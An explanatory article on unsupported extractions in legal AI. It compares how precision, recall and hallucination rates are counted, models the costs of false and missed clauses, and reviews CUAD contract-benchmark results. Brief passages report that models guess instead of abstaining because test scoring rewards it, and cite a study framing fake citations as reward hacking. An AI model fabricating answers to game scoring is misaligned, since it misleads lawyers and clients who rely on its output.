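# Unsupported Extractions in Legal AI: Precision, Recall, Review Work and Trust

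## Extraction, unsupported output, and how errors are counted

Legal extraction means finding specified information in a legal document, such as the date a contract ends, the law that governs it, or the clause that limits one party's liability to the other. Law firms have long given this work to junior staff, and many now also give it to large language models. The models find a great deal, but they sometimes return a clause, figure or citation that the document does not support. This is called an unsupported extraction.

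Published error rates for this kind of work range from about one percent to well over half. Some of that spread comes from differences between models and documents, and a good part from differences in what people count.

In a typical job, a buyer's lawyers go through the seller's contracts before an acquisition closes, looking for anything that should lower the price or stop the purchase. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a technology company that plans to buy a video game company to explain why contract review matters. Suppose the seller has 300 contracts. The lawyers ask a model the same 41 questions about each one, such as when the agreement takes effect and whether assigning it to a third party requires consent. The questions come from the list published with *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), a set of 510 contracts labelled by legal experts.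 For each question, the model receives the whole contract and must either copy out the relevant sentences or return the fixed answer "no related clause". A reviewer then checks the answers against the contracts.

That makes 12,300 answers, and most should be "no related clause". In the CUAD contracts that Liu and colleagues used for testing, about 70% of the questions have no related clause.

### One contract, five outcomes

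The example is a short, invented contract from the pile, a distribution agreement between Harrow Games, the company for sale, and a retailer called Pell. It has four clauses. New York law governs. Pell may not assign the agreement without Harrow's written consent. Harrow's total liability under the agreement shall not exceed $2,000,000. The agreement ends on 31 December 2027. Five of the 41 questions are enough to show every possible outcome.

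| Question | In the contract | Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which law governs? | New York | New York | Correctly found (true positive) |
| Must a party refrain from disparaging the other? | Nothing | "Neither party shall disparage the other" | Fabricated (false positive) |
| Does assignment require consent? | Yes, Harrow's | "No related clause" | Missed (false negative) |
| Is there an exclusivity clause? | Nothing | "No related clause" | Correctly reported absent (true negative) |
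| Is there a cap on liability? | $2,000,000 | $5,000,000 | Right clause, wrong amount |

A reviewer who checks only the model's output will come across the invented disparagement clause and the wrong cap, but not the consent requirement the model missed, which does not appear in the output.

The wrong cap does not fit neatly into the usual categories of true or false positives and negatives, and researchers have classified it differently. Scoring starts from a reference annotation, which is the experts' labelling of the contract. Hendrycks and colleagues count a returned passage as a match if the number of words it shares with the labelled passage, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, is at least 0.5. The sentence capping Harrow's liability has ten words. If only the amount is changed, the two versions share nine of eleven distinct words and score 0.82, so the wrong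 cap counts as correct. That rule suited the systems of 2021, which could only highlight text already in the contract, but a language model that writes out its answer can change a figure.

Liu and colleagues require the answer to cover the labelled passage in full. Under their rule, the $5,000,000 answer is a false negative, just like a clause the model never found, and a false positive can occur only when the contract has no such clause. Their precision score therefore does not count wrong amounts as errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, first credit the model with locating the clause, then have a second model judge whether the content agrees with the reference. Of the two methods, only theirs counts a wrong amount separately from a missed clause.

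### Kinds of unsupported output

The disparagement clause is a fabricated extraction, an item reported as present when the document doesn't contain it. The wrong cap is a content error. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from business documents, also distinguishes values that the source lacks from values recorded incorrectly, and treats both as separate from omissions. It also separates fields that the model explicitly marks as empty from fields it leaves out of its output. The buyer's lawyers can read "no exclusivity clause" as an answer, but a blank could mean that the model never addressed the question.

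Besides numbers, content errors can involve the other categories Yadav and Gurugubelli list, which include dates, the strength of an obligation ("may" for "shall"), its scope, and dropped or added conditions. If the model reported that Pell may never assign the agreement, it would have found the right clause but omitted the condition about Harrow's consent.

Another error is citing the wrong source for a true statement. Suppose the model correctly reports that assignment requires Harrow's consent, but cites the clause on New York law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, call this kind of answer misgrounded. Their example is a response that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They consider errors of this kind potentially more dangerous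 than an invented case, because the cited decision exists and the lawyer has to read it to see the problem.

The mismatch can be much subtler than that. In *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) describe a person who has lost a federal civil suit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A relevant federal rule sets a 30-day limit, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "30 days" that cites the first paragraph would pass any check that the source exists and concerns the right subject, but would be wrong for this person.

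Computer scientists usually call all of this hallucination and divide it into two kinds. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which a factuality hallucination departs from facts about the world and a faithfulness hallucination contradicts, ignores or adds to the supplied text. Extraction requires faithfulness to the supplied text. If Harrow and Pell had raised the cap to $5,000,000 in a later amendment that the model never received, the answer would be factually correct but still unsupported by the contract the model was given.

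### The standard measures

This example uses invented counts for 1,000 of the 12,300 answers. In it, 300 of the questions have a clause to find and 700 have none, and the answers divide as follows.

| Model's answer | Clause present (300) | No such clause (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Right clause, right content | 180 | – |
| Right clause, wrong content | 90 | – |
| Clause that does not exist | – | 140 |
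| "No related clause" | 30 | 560 |

If the 90 content errors count as found, there are 270 true positives (TP), 140 false positives (FP), 30 false negatives (FN) and 560 true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 270 / 410 = 65.9% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 270 / 300 = 90.0% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 140 / 700 = 20.0% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 76.1% |
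| F2 | 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) | 83.9% |

Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of items present that the model returns. The false-positive rate is the share of questions with no true answer for which the model returns something anyway. Yadav and Gurugubelli call this the false-acceptance rate, and use "false-rejection rate" for the share of present clauses that the model misses.

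F1 and F2 each combine precision and recall into one number. F1 weights them equally, while F2 favours recall. In terms of counts, F2 is 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), so one missed clause weighs as much as four false ones. The hypothetical model misses few clauses but fabricates many, which is why its F2 is almost eight points above its F1. Choosing between the two scores involves judging which error matters more.

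Every figure here except the false-positive rate overstates the model's performance, because it counts a wrong liability cap as a success. If only the 180 answers with the right content count as correct, and each content error counts as both a false item and a missed true one, precision drops to 43.9%, recall to 60.0%, F1 to 50.7% and F2 to 55.9%. The false-positive rate stays at 20% because its calculation excludes the 90 answers with content errors.

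Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of questions for which a true item exists. If the same model, with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, is asked 1,000 questions about rare clauses that only 50 of the contracts contain, it finds 45 and fabricates 190, and precision falls from 66% to 19%. A precision figure from one set of contracts carries over to another only if the clauses are about equally common in both. The false-positive rate carries over better. For the buyer's 300 contracts, a rate of 20% would mean about 1,700 clauses that do not exist.

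Some of these rates are undefined in certain cases. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested an older extraction model on 102 contracts, all of which have a title and named parties. Since no contract lacks an answer to those two questions, calculating the false-positive rate would mean dividing by zero. On the question about source code escrow, which means depositing a program's code with a third party, Tekin's set-up returned nothing for any contract. Its false-positive rate was therefore 0%, but it missed all five escrow passages in the contracts.

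### Why a hallucination rate is not one minus precision

One minus precision has a settled meaning: the wrong share of what the model returned. "Hallucination rate" has none. Writers differ over which errors go on top of the fraction and what goes beneath it, and the same 1,000 answers yield all of these rates:

| Errors counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 140 fabricated clauses | 700 questions with no true answer | 20% |
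| 230 fabricated or wrong clauses | All 1,000 questions | 23% |
| 90 clauses with wrong content | 270 clauses correctly located | 33% |
| 230 fabricated or wrong clauses | 410 returned items | 56% |
| 230 fabricated or wrong clauses | 260 questions not answered correctly | 88% |

Each has a counterpart in recent research. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, including abstentions, which gives 23% here. It also reports the error rate among answered questions alone, which is 56% here. The two rates differ only because the first includes the 590 "no related clause" answers in its denominator, so the first equals the second multiplied by the share of questions on which the model returned something (41%). A reviewer who opens each returned clause will find more than half of them faulty, yet a vendor could accurately report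 a 23% hallucination rate for the same output.

The 88% figure uses the method of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of general knowledge that leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Its rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is a reasonable measure of a model's habits, but it is very misleading if read as the share of bad output.

Yadav and Gurugubelli report two error rates for four models on real contracts. The first is the rate of wrong content among the clauses a model located, and the second also counts fabricated clauses. The models rank differently on the two rates. Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest first rate of the four, 50.9%, but the highest second rate, 65.5%.

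Abstention can change a model's hallucination rate just as much without the model getting any more answers right. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about people, places and other entities, two models each gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but one had a hallucination rate of 30.0% and the other 58.7%. The model with the lower rate declined to answer almost a third of the questions, while the other declined hardly any. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question earns a perfect score for faithfulness.

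Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. Magesh and colleagues judge whole responses, so one false statement in a long, otherwise sound answer makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. Taranukhin and Shwartz break answers into separate legal claims. The 18 short answers in their pilot contain 42 pairs of claim and authority, and they score some measures per answer and others per pair. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), on programming models that recommend nonexistent software packages, reports both the share of named packages that are false and the share of responses that contain at least one false name. A refusal names no package, so it lowers the second rate without changing the first. If the buyer's lawyers counted errors by contract, the invented model would average more than nine unsupported items per contract, and almost every contract would contain at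 least one.

Precision can also depend on what is counted. Tekin's model often returned several overlapping versions of one passage. Across the 30,464 strings it returned, precision was 8.2% when counting labelled passages recovered and 20.3% when counting every string that matched a labelled passage. The second figure comes closer to what a reviewer reading down the list would see, though Tekin did not measure reading time.

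Vendors add their own definitions of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues quote a Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to use the term only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, and a press release from the same company that used it for plausible but false responses in general. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is accurate if a citation only has to link to a real document. Magesh and colleagues note that, by this test, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

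### Why models return text that the document lacks

A language model can produce a clause that is not in a contract even when it has the full contract in its input, because it generates a likely continuation of that input rather than looking the clause up as a search function does. The input includes the question, and a question about disparagement makes a disparagement clause a likely continuation.

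Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to training. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that this produces some errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to judge their models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If each mistake loses nine points, guessing raises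 the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

They add that the incentive remains when a model can search for documents, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds no firm answer. The argument needs some adjusting for contracts, where "no related clause" is often the correct answer and receives full marks on a contract test. The theory can explain a habit of answering that a model carries over from its general training.

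Interpretability research suggests a possible mechanism for unsupported extractions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that makes a model decline to answer by default. Features that signal a familiar name switch this circuit off, and when they fire by mistake, the model answers even though it lacks the information. The researchers produced both refusals and hallucinations by intervening on this mechanism. It is natural, though speculative, to guess that a familiar type of clause also switches the circuit off.

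Another explanation is that what a model has learned overrides what it is given. Yadav and Gurugubelli explain wrong amounts this way. Their prompt specified what did not count as each kind of numeric clause, but errors stayed high. They concluded that a learned expectation, such as caps usually being $5 million or $10 million, overrode the instructions. They inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not test it separately.

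*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea that a model's memory can override the text it is given. Nine models turned short sets of facts into sentences. Some of the facts were true, some were altered to be false, and some were about invented entities. If memory regularly overrode the input, the models should have reproduced the altered facts much less faithfully than the true ones, but the difference was 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was more than three times as large when scored by a different model, which agreed less well with human raters. Memory did clearly displace the text in some cases. For example, one model was told that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013 and wrote 1620, the true date. The experiment gives little reason to think memory is the main cause, but its inputs were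 only a few lines long, and a contract can run to a hundred pages.

Models seem to invent more answers when they are given longer documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) built documents from a database so that he knew exactly what they contained. He then asked 35 freely downloadable models about people and things that appeared nowhere in them. With about 32,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one), the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of these questions. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take that much text invented answers more than 10% of the time. Settings that made the output more random reduced fabrication in most models, so randomness was not the cause.

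Roig also found that finding facts and not inventing them are separate abilities. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), which introduced the test method, reports, for example, that DeepSeek-V3, given 128,000 tokens, correctly answered 88.3% of questions about facts in a single document but fabricated answers to 30.4% of questions about things that did not exist. Testing a model only on clauses that are present would not measure this fabrication.

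Instructions reduce unsupported output but can also cause omissions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an experiment with 42,845 generated answers, found that telling models they could abstain reduced invented citations in every type of question tested. *Not All Needles Are Found* reports that prompts against making things up brought most models close to perfect faithfulness. Under such a prompt, however, ChatGPT-5-mini also returned "not mentioned" for facts that were in the text.

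## Theory: what false and missed extractions cost

Telling a model not to invent clauses can make it miss real ones, and most other ways of tuning an extraction tool involve a similar trade-off. A legal team therefore has to decide how many extra misses it will accept in return for fewer false items.

The argument for putting precision first has four premises. Lawyers must check every item the tool returns. False items therefore use up paid time. Some false items get past the check and do harm. When false items are frequent, reviewers come to distrust or ignore the tool.

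### The premises and the objections to them

How much a lawyer has to check depends on what they know about the tool's reliability. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on reliance on legal AI, argues that someone with no evidence of where a tool tends to fail must either verify everything or accept significant risk. Better evidence can reduce the amount of checking. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services and estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. The estimate was 100% when the tool gave no sign of its confidence and 49% when it had to cite a source and state its confidence for each item, although errors then stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 set-ups. The method also depends on confidence scores that track accuracy, and when the models summarised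 real filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

In principle, a tool could be accurate enough that checking it is a waste of time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) puts the threshold at an error rate of κ / (c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, R the time to repair it, and c the time lost to an error that nobody finds. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that escapes takes ten hours, the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85% of drafts. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool is below that threshold would take 352 checked drafts in a row without an error. Few legal teams will have that many for each type of document they handle, so for most of them the first premise holds.

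The second premise, that false items waste paid time, is true, but the waste may be small. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) points out that a lawyer can often dismiss an irrelevant email from its subject line, while a relevant one may need a full reading and then a decision about whether legal privilege protects it. The paper reports little published data on the difference. Hourly rates also vary widely, in its examples from $40 for a contract attorney to $1,000 for an associate at a large firm.

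A reviewer can quickly reject an invented clause if the tool quotes its wording and gives a section number, because they only have to look there. If the tool reports a non-disparagement clause without a quotation or section number, the reviewer may have to read the whole contract to confirm that there isn't one. A false item then takes longer to check than a true one.

The most serious objection is to the third premise, that some false items escape and do harm. A reviewer can see a false item on the screen, compare it with the contract and reject it. But a missed clause gives the reviewer nothing to check, so it stays missed unless someone rereads the document or the other party invokes it. Ahuja makes a similar distinction for one of the six tasks, screening names against a reference list, where a miss is a regulatory incident and a false match is only an operational cost.

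However, a reviewer can overlook a false extraction even though it is visible in the output. A liability cap of $5,000,000 looks no more suspicious than the correct $2,000,000, and a reviewer who skims will accept either. The objection therefore holds only to the extent that reviewers catch false items. The only harm is the time spent on those items if reviewers catch them all, but when they catch few, false items do as much damage as misses, or more.

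Distrust, the subject of the fourth premise, isn't always a loss. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks a tool is ten times less reliable than it is wastes about 7 minutes per draft on unnecessary checking. One who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of review time but loses about 33 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. Lijo tested the second case by having an AI model review business briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the truth. On this reasoning, a tool whose errors keep reviewers alert may be safer than one that fails so rarely that they become less careful.

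If poor precision makes reviewers stop reading the output, they lose the true items along with the false ones, so recall becomes poor too. Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, the fullest defence of recall among these works, treats this as a practical limit. Before tuning a tool, its developers should ask reviewers how much output they are willing to check, then maximise recall within that amount.

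### A cost model

If P is precision, a reviewer checks 1/P items for each correct one. For the invented model described earlier, that is about 1.5 items, or 2.3 if wrong amounts count as errors.

The cost of a single false item, C_FP, has two parts:

C_FP = v + (1 − s) × h

Here v is the time it takes to check an item, s is the share of false items that the reviewer catches, and h is the harm done by one that gets through. The cost of a missed item, C_FN, is similar:

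C_FN = (1 − r) × m − v

In this formula, m is the harm a miss does if nobody remedies it, and r is the share of misses that somebody does remedy, for instance because a colleague happens to read the contract. The formula subtracts v because a true item would also have needed checking if the tool had returned it. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the standard source for this kind of calculation, Elkan (2001) warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines and get contradictory results. Elkan also notes that costs can be measured in time as well as money, and everything below is in minutes.

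Suppose the tool has found a doubtful passage, and p is the probability that it is a correct answer. Returning it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it may be false. Withholding it has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because it may be true. Returning it is the better choice when the first cost is lower than the second, which is to say when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Under Elkan's rule, as given in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), the threshold is 50% if both errors carry the same penalty. It rises if false items are penalized more and falls if misses are. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for language model tests follow the same rule, and so does the scoring in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that search a set of documents before answering. A wrong answer in that test loses four points, which puts the threshold at 80%.

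Two invented cases show how much the threshold can vary. In one, the buyer's lawyers want to find every contract that lets a customer leave if Harrow Games changes owners. In the other, a litigator is searching a long deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) for passages in which the witness admits knowing about a defect. The witness says similar things several times, so one missed passage rarely matters, but a false quotation in a filed brief could take 100 hours to deal with.

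| | Change-of-control clauses | Quotations from testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check an item (v) | 2 | 3 |
| False items caught (s) | 95% | 95% |
| Harm of a false item that gets through (h) | 60 | 6,000 |
| Cost of a false item (C_FP) | 5 | 303 |
| Misses made good another way (r) | 50% | 80% |
| Harm of a miss that is not made good (m) | 1,200 | 120 |
| Cost of a miss (C_FN) | 598 | 21 |
| Return the item if p is above | 0.8% | 94% |

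The buyer's lawyers should want to see a passage even if it has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a change-of-control clause, while the litigator should want to see only extractions that are nearly certain to be correct. Recall therefore matters more for the buyer's lawyers and precision matters more for the litigator, even though the reviewers are equally careful in both cases.

The litigator's threshold depends almost entirely on the 5% of false quotations that checking misses. If checking caught every false quotation, C_FP would be just the three minutes of checking time, and the threshold would drop from 94% to 12.5%. For the buyer's lawyers, checking quality hardly affects the choice. Even if they caught no false items, their threshold would rise only to about 9%.

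*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a real example of the litigator's situation from outside law, a system that looks for internal ocean waves in satellite radar images. Its developers put precision first because each false detection takes up an expert's time, while a missed wave can still be found when the satellite passes again 12 days later or when an improved model reprocesses the archive. They still require a recall of at least 80%, and they expect to give recall more weight as the two kinds of error become closer to equally harmful. By contrast, a buyer's lawyers usually get one pass through the contracts before the deal closes.

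The rule also allows a different threshold for each type of clause. A tool could return governing-law clauses only when the probability that they are correct is fairly high, and change-of-control clauses even when it is low. Both settings require a usable probability for each item, which Ahuja found missing from the models' summaries of real filings.

### Rare clauses

Precision falls with prevalence, as the earlier example of rare clauses showed. If π is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

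Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In this example, a tool with 88% recall and a 12% false-positive rate answers 10,000 questions at each of three prevalence levels.

| Prevalence | True items returned | False items returned | Precision | Items checked per correct item | Items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2,816 | 816 | 78% | 1.3 | 384 |
| 5% | 440 | 1,140 | 28% | 3.6 | 60 |
| 1% | 88 | 1,188 | 7% | 14.5 | 12 |

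Most of what the tool returns is right at 32% prevalence, but at 1% the reviewer rejects more than 13 items for each one kept and might understandably give up on the tool.

Yet the reviewer at 1% prevalence also has the least to check: 1,276 items, compared with 3,632 at 32%. Berry's core argument is that the amount of output tires people. The ratio of output to input is πR / P, which comes to about 13% in the bottom row, so the reviewer looks at one answer in eight and still sees 88% of the rare clauses. If a reviewer will tolerate output up to a fifth the size of the input, a tool with perfect recall needs 50% precision when one item in ten is relevant, but only 5% when one in a hundred is.

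Berry compares two hypothetical tools on input where 10% of the items are true. One has 100% recall and 50% precision, the other 90% recall and 70% precision. The second has the higher F1 score, 78.75% against 66.7%. But the first tool's output is only 20% of the input, compared with 12.9% for the second, and Berry would gladly check the extra 7.1% of the input to get the last tenth of the true items.

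Berry also proposes setting the weight β in the F-score to 1/π, because finding one true item by hand means examining 1/π items on average. At 10% prevalence, β would be 10. The formula squares β, so one miss would weigh as much as 100 false items, although Berry's reasoning supports only 10. Berry suspects that the squaring is a mistake. The proposal also measures the effort of finding an item by hand, which can be very different from the harm of missing it.

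This analysis applies to tasks that nobody can skip, where true items are rare and anything less than full recall is a serious failing. Berry includes electronic discovery, the search for relevant documents in litigation, among these tasks, but says the analysis is not useful when true items are common. About 30% of the questions in the CUAD test contracts have a clause to find, so the argument is weaker for a general contract summary than for a search for a few unusual clauses.

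Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) are more cautious in *HALLMARK*, which tests tools that look for fabricated or faulty references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are faulty, as they assume, the best tools raise six to ten flags for each real problem, and the most aggressive raise more than 35. They conclude that false positives, more than misses, determine whether a journal or conference can use such a tool, because a person has to check every flag.

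Their figures also show how much recall users can lose by choosing a tool for its precision. In 1,000 references with 20 faulty ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent tools at this prevalence, would find about 10 and wrongly flag 49. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would find about 18 and wrongly flag 158. Switching to Claude would add about 12 false flags for each additional faulty reference found, which is worthwhile only if missing a faulty reference does more than 12 times as much harm as a false flag. Kim and colleagues accept that ranking tools by recall may make sense for some combinations of prevalence, costs and available reviewers.

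### If someone has to reread everything

So far we have assumed that reviewers look only at what the tool returns. If they also have to search for what it missed, precision loses most of its value.

For the buyer's 300 contracts, the hypothetical model returned about 5,040 items, of which about 1,720 were clauses that do not exist. At two minutes per item, checking the output takes 168 hours, including 57 hours on the nonexistent clauses. Eliminating those clauses would cut the checking time by about a third.

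Now suppose the lawyers also read every contract in full because they don't trust the tool's recall. ACC Docket's *Hunting for the Sharpest Tools in the AI Shed*, an article for in-house lawyers, assumes that an excellent lawyer needs 90 minutes to read a typical agreement and extract its business terms. For 300 contracts that is 450 hours, which brings the total to 618, or 168 more than with no tool. Eliminating every invented clause would still save 57 hours, but that is now only 9% of the work. The lawyers could recover some of the extra 168 hours by checking the output as they read, which would further reduce what better precision could save. Recall good enough to make the full reading unnecessary would save 450 hours.

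Berry concluded in an older paper, *Requirements for Tools for Hairy Requirements or Software Engineering Tasks*, that a tool with less than 100% recall may be useless, because a person has to find what is missing. That standard is too strict if people miss things too. Berry's 2026 article compares the tool's recall with what an expert achieves by hand, which is 85% in its example. If the buyer's lawyers would find 85% of the clauses by hand and the tool finds 90%, they don't need to reread everything to match their usual recall. If the tool finds only 60%, they still have to do the work by hand, and its precision is almost irrelevant.

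### The verification-value paradox

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) presents the best-known version of the claim that checking cancels out the benefits of legal AI. It defines the net value of an AI tool as the efficiency gained minus the cost of verification. Lawyers have duties of honesty to the court and to clients, and language models have no built-in connection to the truth, so someone has to check the models' output manually. Yuvaraj argues that the need for verification grows correspondingly as AI takes over more of the work, and that the net value is often negligible.

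Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates this with a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. The model's answer cites 25 cases. Confirming that each exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more, though that figure is the article's guess and was not measured.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, mainly objects that Yuvaraj presents no new data, studies of practitioners or timings of lawyers at work. It adds that only one paragraph in 28 pages covers lawyers who never go to court. It also argues that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and experts, so only the additional checking that AI requires should count against it, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. The critique has little data of its own, though, and a reader replied in the comments that checking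 a case that doesn't exist can take a long time because there is nothing to find. In a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj fairly describes the claim as a hypothesis.

In Lijo's model, more important work does need more checking, as Yuvaraj says, but the checking grows much more slowly than the stakes, which gives some reason to doubt the "correspondingly". With the figures used above, the best checking time for a draft is about 12 minutes if one draft in ten contains an error. Making an escaped error ten times as costly adds roughly another 12 minutes. That could wipe out the benefit on a 15-minute task but leave plenty on one that takes a day. The result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, and Lijo reports that the exact pattern doesn't hold under other assumptions.

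Yuvaraj's idea of verification covers completeness as well as accuracy, which matters more for extraction than the critique implies. Verifying completeness means looking for missed extractions, and in the 300-contract example that search made the tool a net loss. The paradox is therefore a poor argument for precision, because it is strongest when recall is too low to trust.

The few timings available suggest that checking removes much, but not all, of the time saved. In a trial reported by ACC Docket, five older contract tools saved 16% to 36% of the time on 48 commercial agreements. On average, the tools were right less than half the time about liability limits, notice provisions and insurance requirements, so some of that saving may have come with lower quality. For professional work more generally, Lijo contrasts two figures from OpenAI's GDPval test. OpenAI's announcement said that leading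 models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but the work went 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast when the total included an expert's time to review GPT-5's output and redo what failed.

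## Contract tests: clauses returned where none exist

To measure how often a tool invents clauses, researchers need contracts whose missing clauses are already known. They usually use CUAD, the source of the buyer's 41 questions. Hendrycks and colleagues built it with The Atticus Project, a non-profit of legal experts, from 510 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The contracts cover 25 types of agreement and run from a few pages to more than a hundred. They are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most contracts, so they contain clauses that an ordinary company might have in only one or two of its own.

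Law students labelled the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training, and three more annotators checked each label. The team also ran keyword searches and a commercial contract tool to catch what the students had missed, then reviewed every extra clause the tool proposed. This produced 13,101 labelled clauses.

Researchers usually test on 102 of the contracts. Each contract has 41 questions, for a total of 4,182. By Tekin's count, 2,938 of these (70%) have no labelled answer. Any clause a tool returns for those questions counts as a false positive.

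The count of false extractions depends on how accurate the labels are. If the annotators overlooked a clause, the test marks a tool wrong for finding it. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left out CUAD, partly because a manual inspection suggested that its annotations needed revisiting.

### Precision at a fixed recall

The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 gave each passage a confidence score, so a user could lower the cutoff until the tool found a chosen share of the clauses (the recall). The best of the ten models, DeBERTa-xlarge, had 44.0% precision at 80% recall and 17.8% at 90%. The other nine had zero precision at 90% recall.

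For every 100 clauses in the contracts, the 80% setting returns about 102 false passages and the 90% setting returns about 416. The 90% setting finds ten more clauses, with about 31 extra false passages for each.

Scoring a tool this way assumes that lawyers first decide how many clauses they can accept missing, then tolerate whatever false output results. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision here because the task is to find a few relevant clauses in a large amount of text, and that 80% recall may be enough for some lawyers. They compare using the tool with reading the whole contract. At 30% precision, a lawyer reads about two irrelevant clauses for each relevant one, which is little work by comparison. They offer no survey or timing of lawyers to support this.

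They also trained their models to return more clauses. Over 99% of the stretches of text in the training data contained no relevant clause, and a model trained on such data usually learns to return nothing. To prevent this, they gave the stretches with no relevant clause less weight.

Whether one more clause is worth 31 false passages depends on how much worse a miss is than a false passage. In the earlier invented example, missing a change-of-control clause cost about 120 times as much as returning a false one, so the buyer's lawyers should accept the trade. The litigator looking for quotations should refuse it, because a false item was far worse than a miss in that case.

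### An older model tuned for 90% recall

Tekin tested a version of RoBERTa, another model of that generation, already trained on CUAD. It can only mark passages in the contract, so its false items are real contract text that does not answer the question. For each clause type, Tekin used 62 other contracts to find the highest cutoff that recovered 90% of the labelled passages. No cutoff achieved that for 12 types, so Tekin used the lowest one available for those.

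On the 102 test contracts, the model recovered 2,172 of 2,643 labelled passages, a recall of 82.2%. It returned 30,464 strings of text, of which 6,192 matched a labelled passage and 24,272 did not.

Those counts show how the two precision figures given earlier can both be right. CUAD's rule counts each recovered passage once, however many strings match it, which gives 2,172 / (2,172 + 24,272), or 8.2%. Counting every matching string gives 6,192 / 30,464, or 20.3%. The second figure is higher because the model returned, on average, nearly three matching strings for each passage it recovered.

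A reviewer has to read 14 strings for each passage recovered, or roughly 300 per contract. About three of the 14 are versions of the passage, and the other 11 are irrelevant. A lawyer who spent more than 18 seconds on each string would need longer than the 90 minutes that ACC Docket's article allowed for reading a whole agreement and extracting its terms. Software that merged the overlapping strings would shorten the list, but Tekin did not test that or measure review time.

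The model returned something for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions with no answer, a false-positive rate of 45.4%. It returned 19,562 strings for those questions, almost two-thirds of its output.

In Tekin's results, 11 of the 41 clause types account for 942 of the 1,335 false answers. For each of those 11, the model returned an answer for at least 98% of the contracts that had no such clause, including all 95 without a non-disparagement clause. The combined rate for the other 30 types is about 20%, and the model made no such errors on the 19 contracts without a governing law clause. The cutoffs explain at least some of the difference between types, since non-disparagement is one of those for which Tekin had to use the lowest cutoff.

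Change of control, the clause the buyer's lawyers were looking for, is also among the 11. The model returned passages for 75 of the 76 contracts that lacked the clause, and its precision on this clause was 2.5%. In the earlier example, the threshold for showing such a passage was 0.8%, so even this list would be worth checking. But the model missed 27% of the labelled change-of-control passages. Lawyers who need nearly all of them would still have to read the contracts, and checking the list would add to that work.

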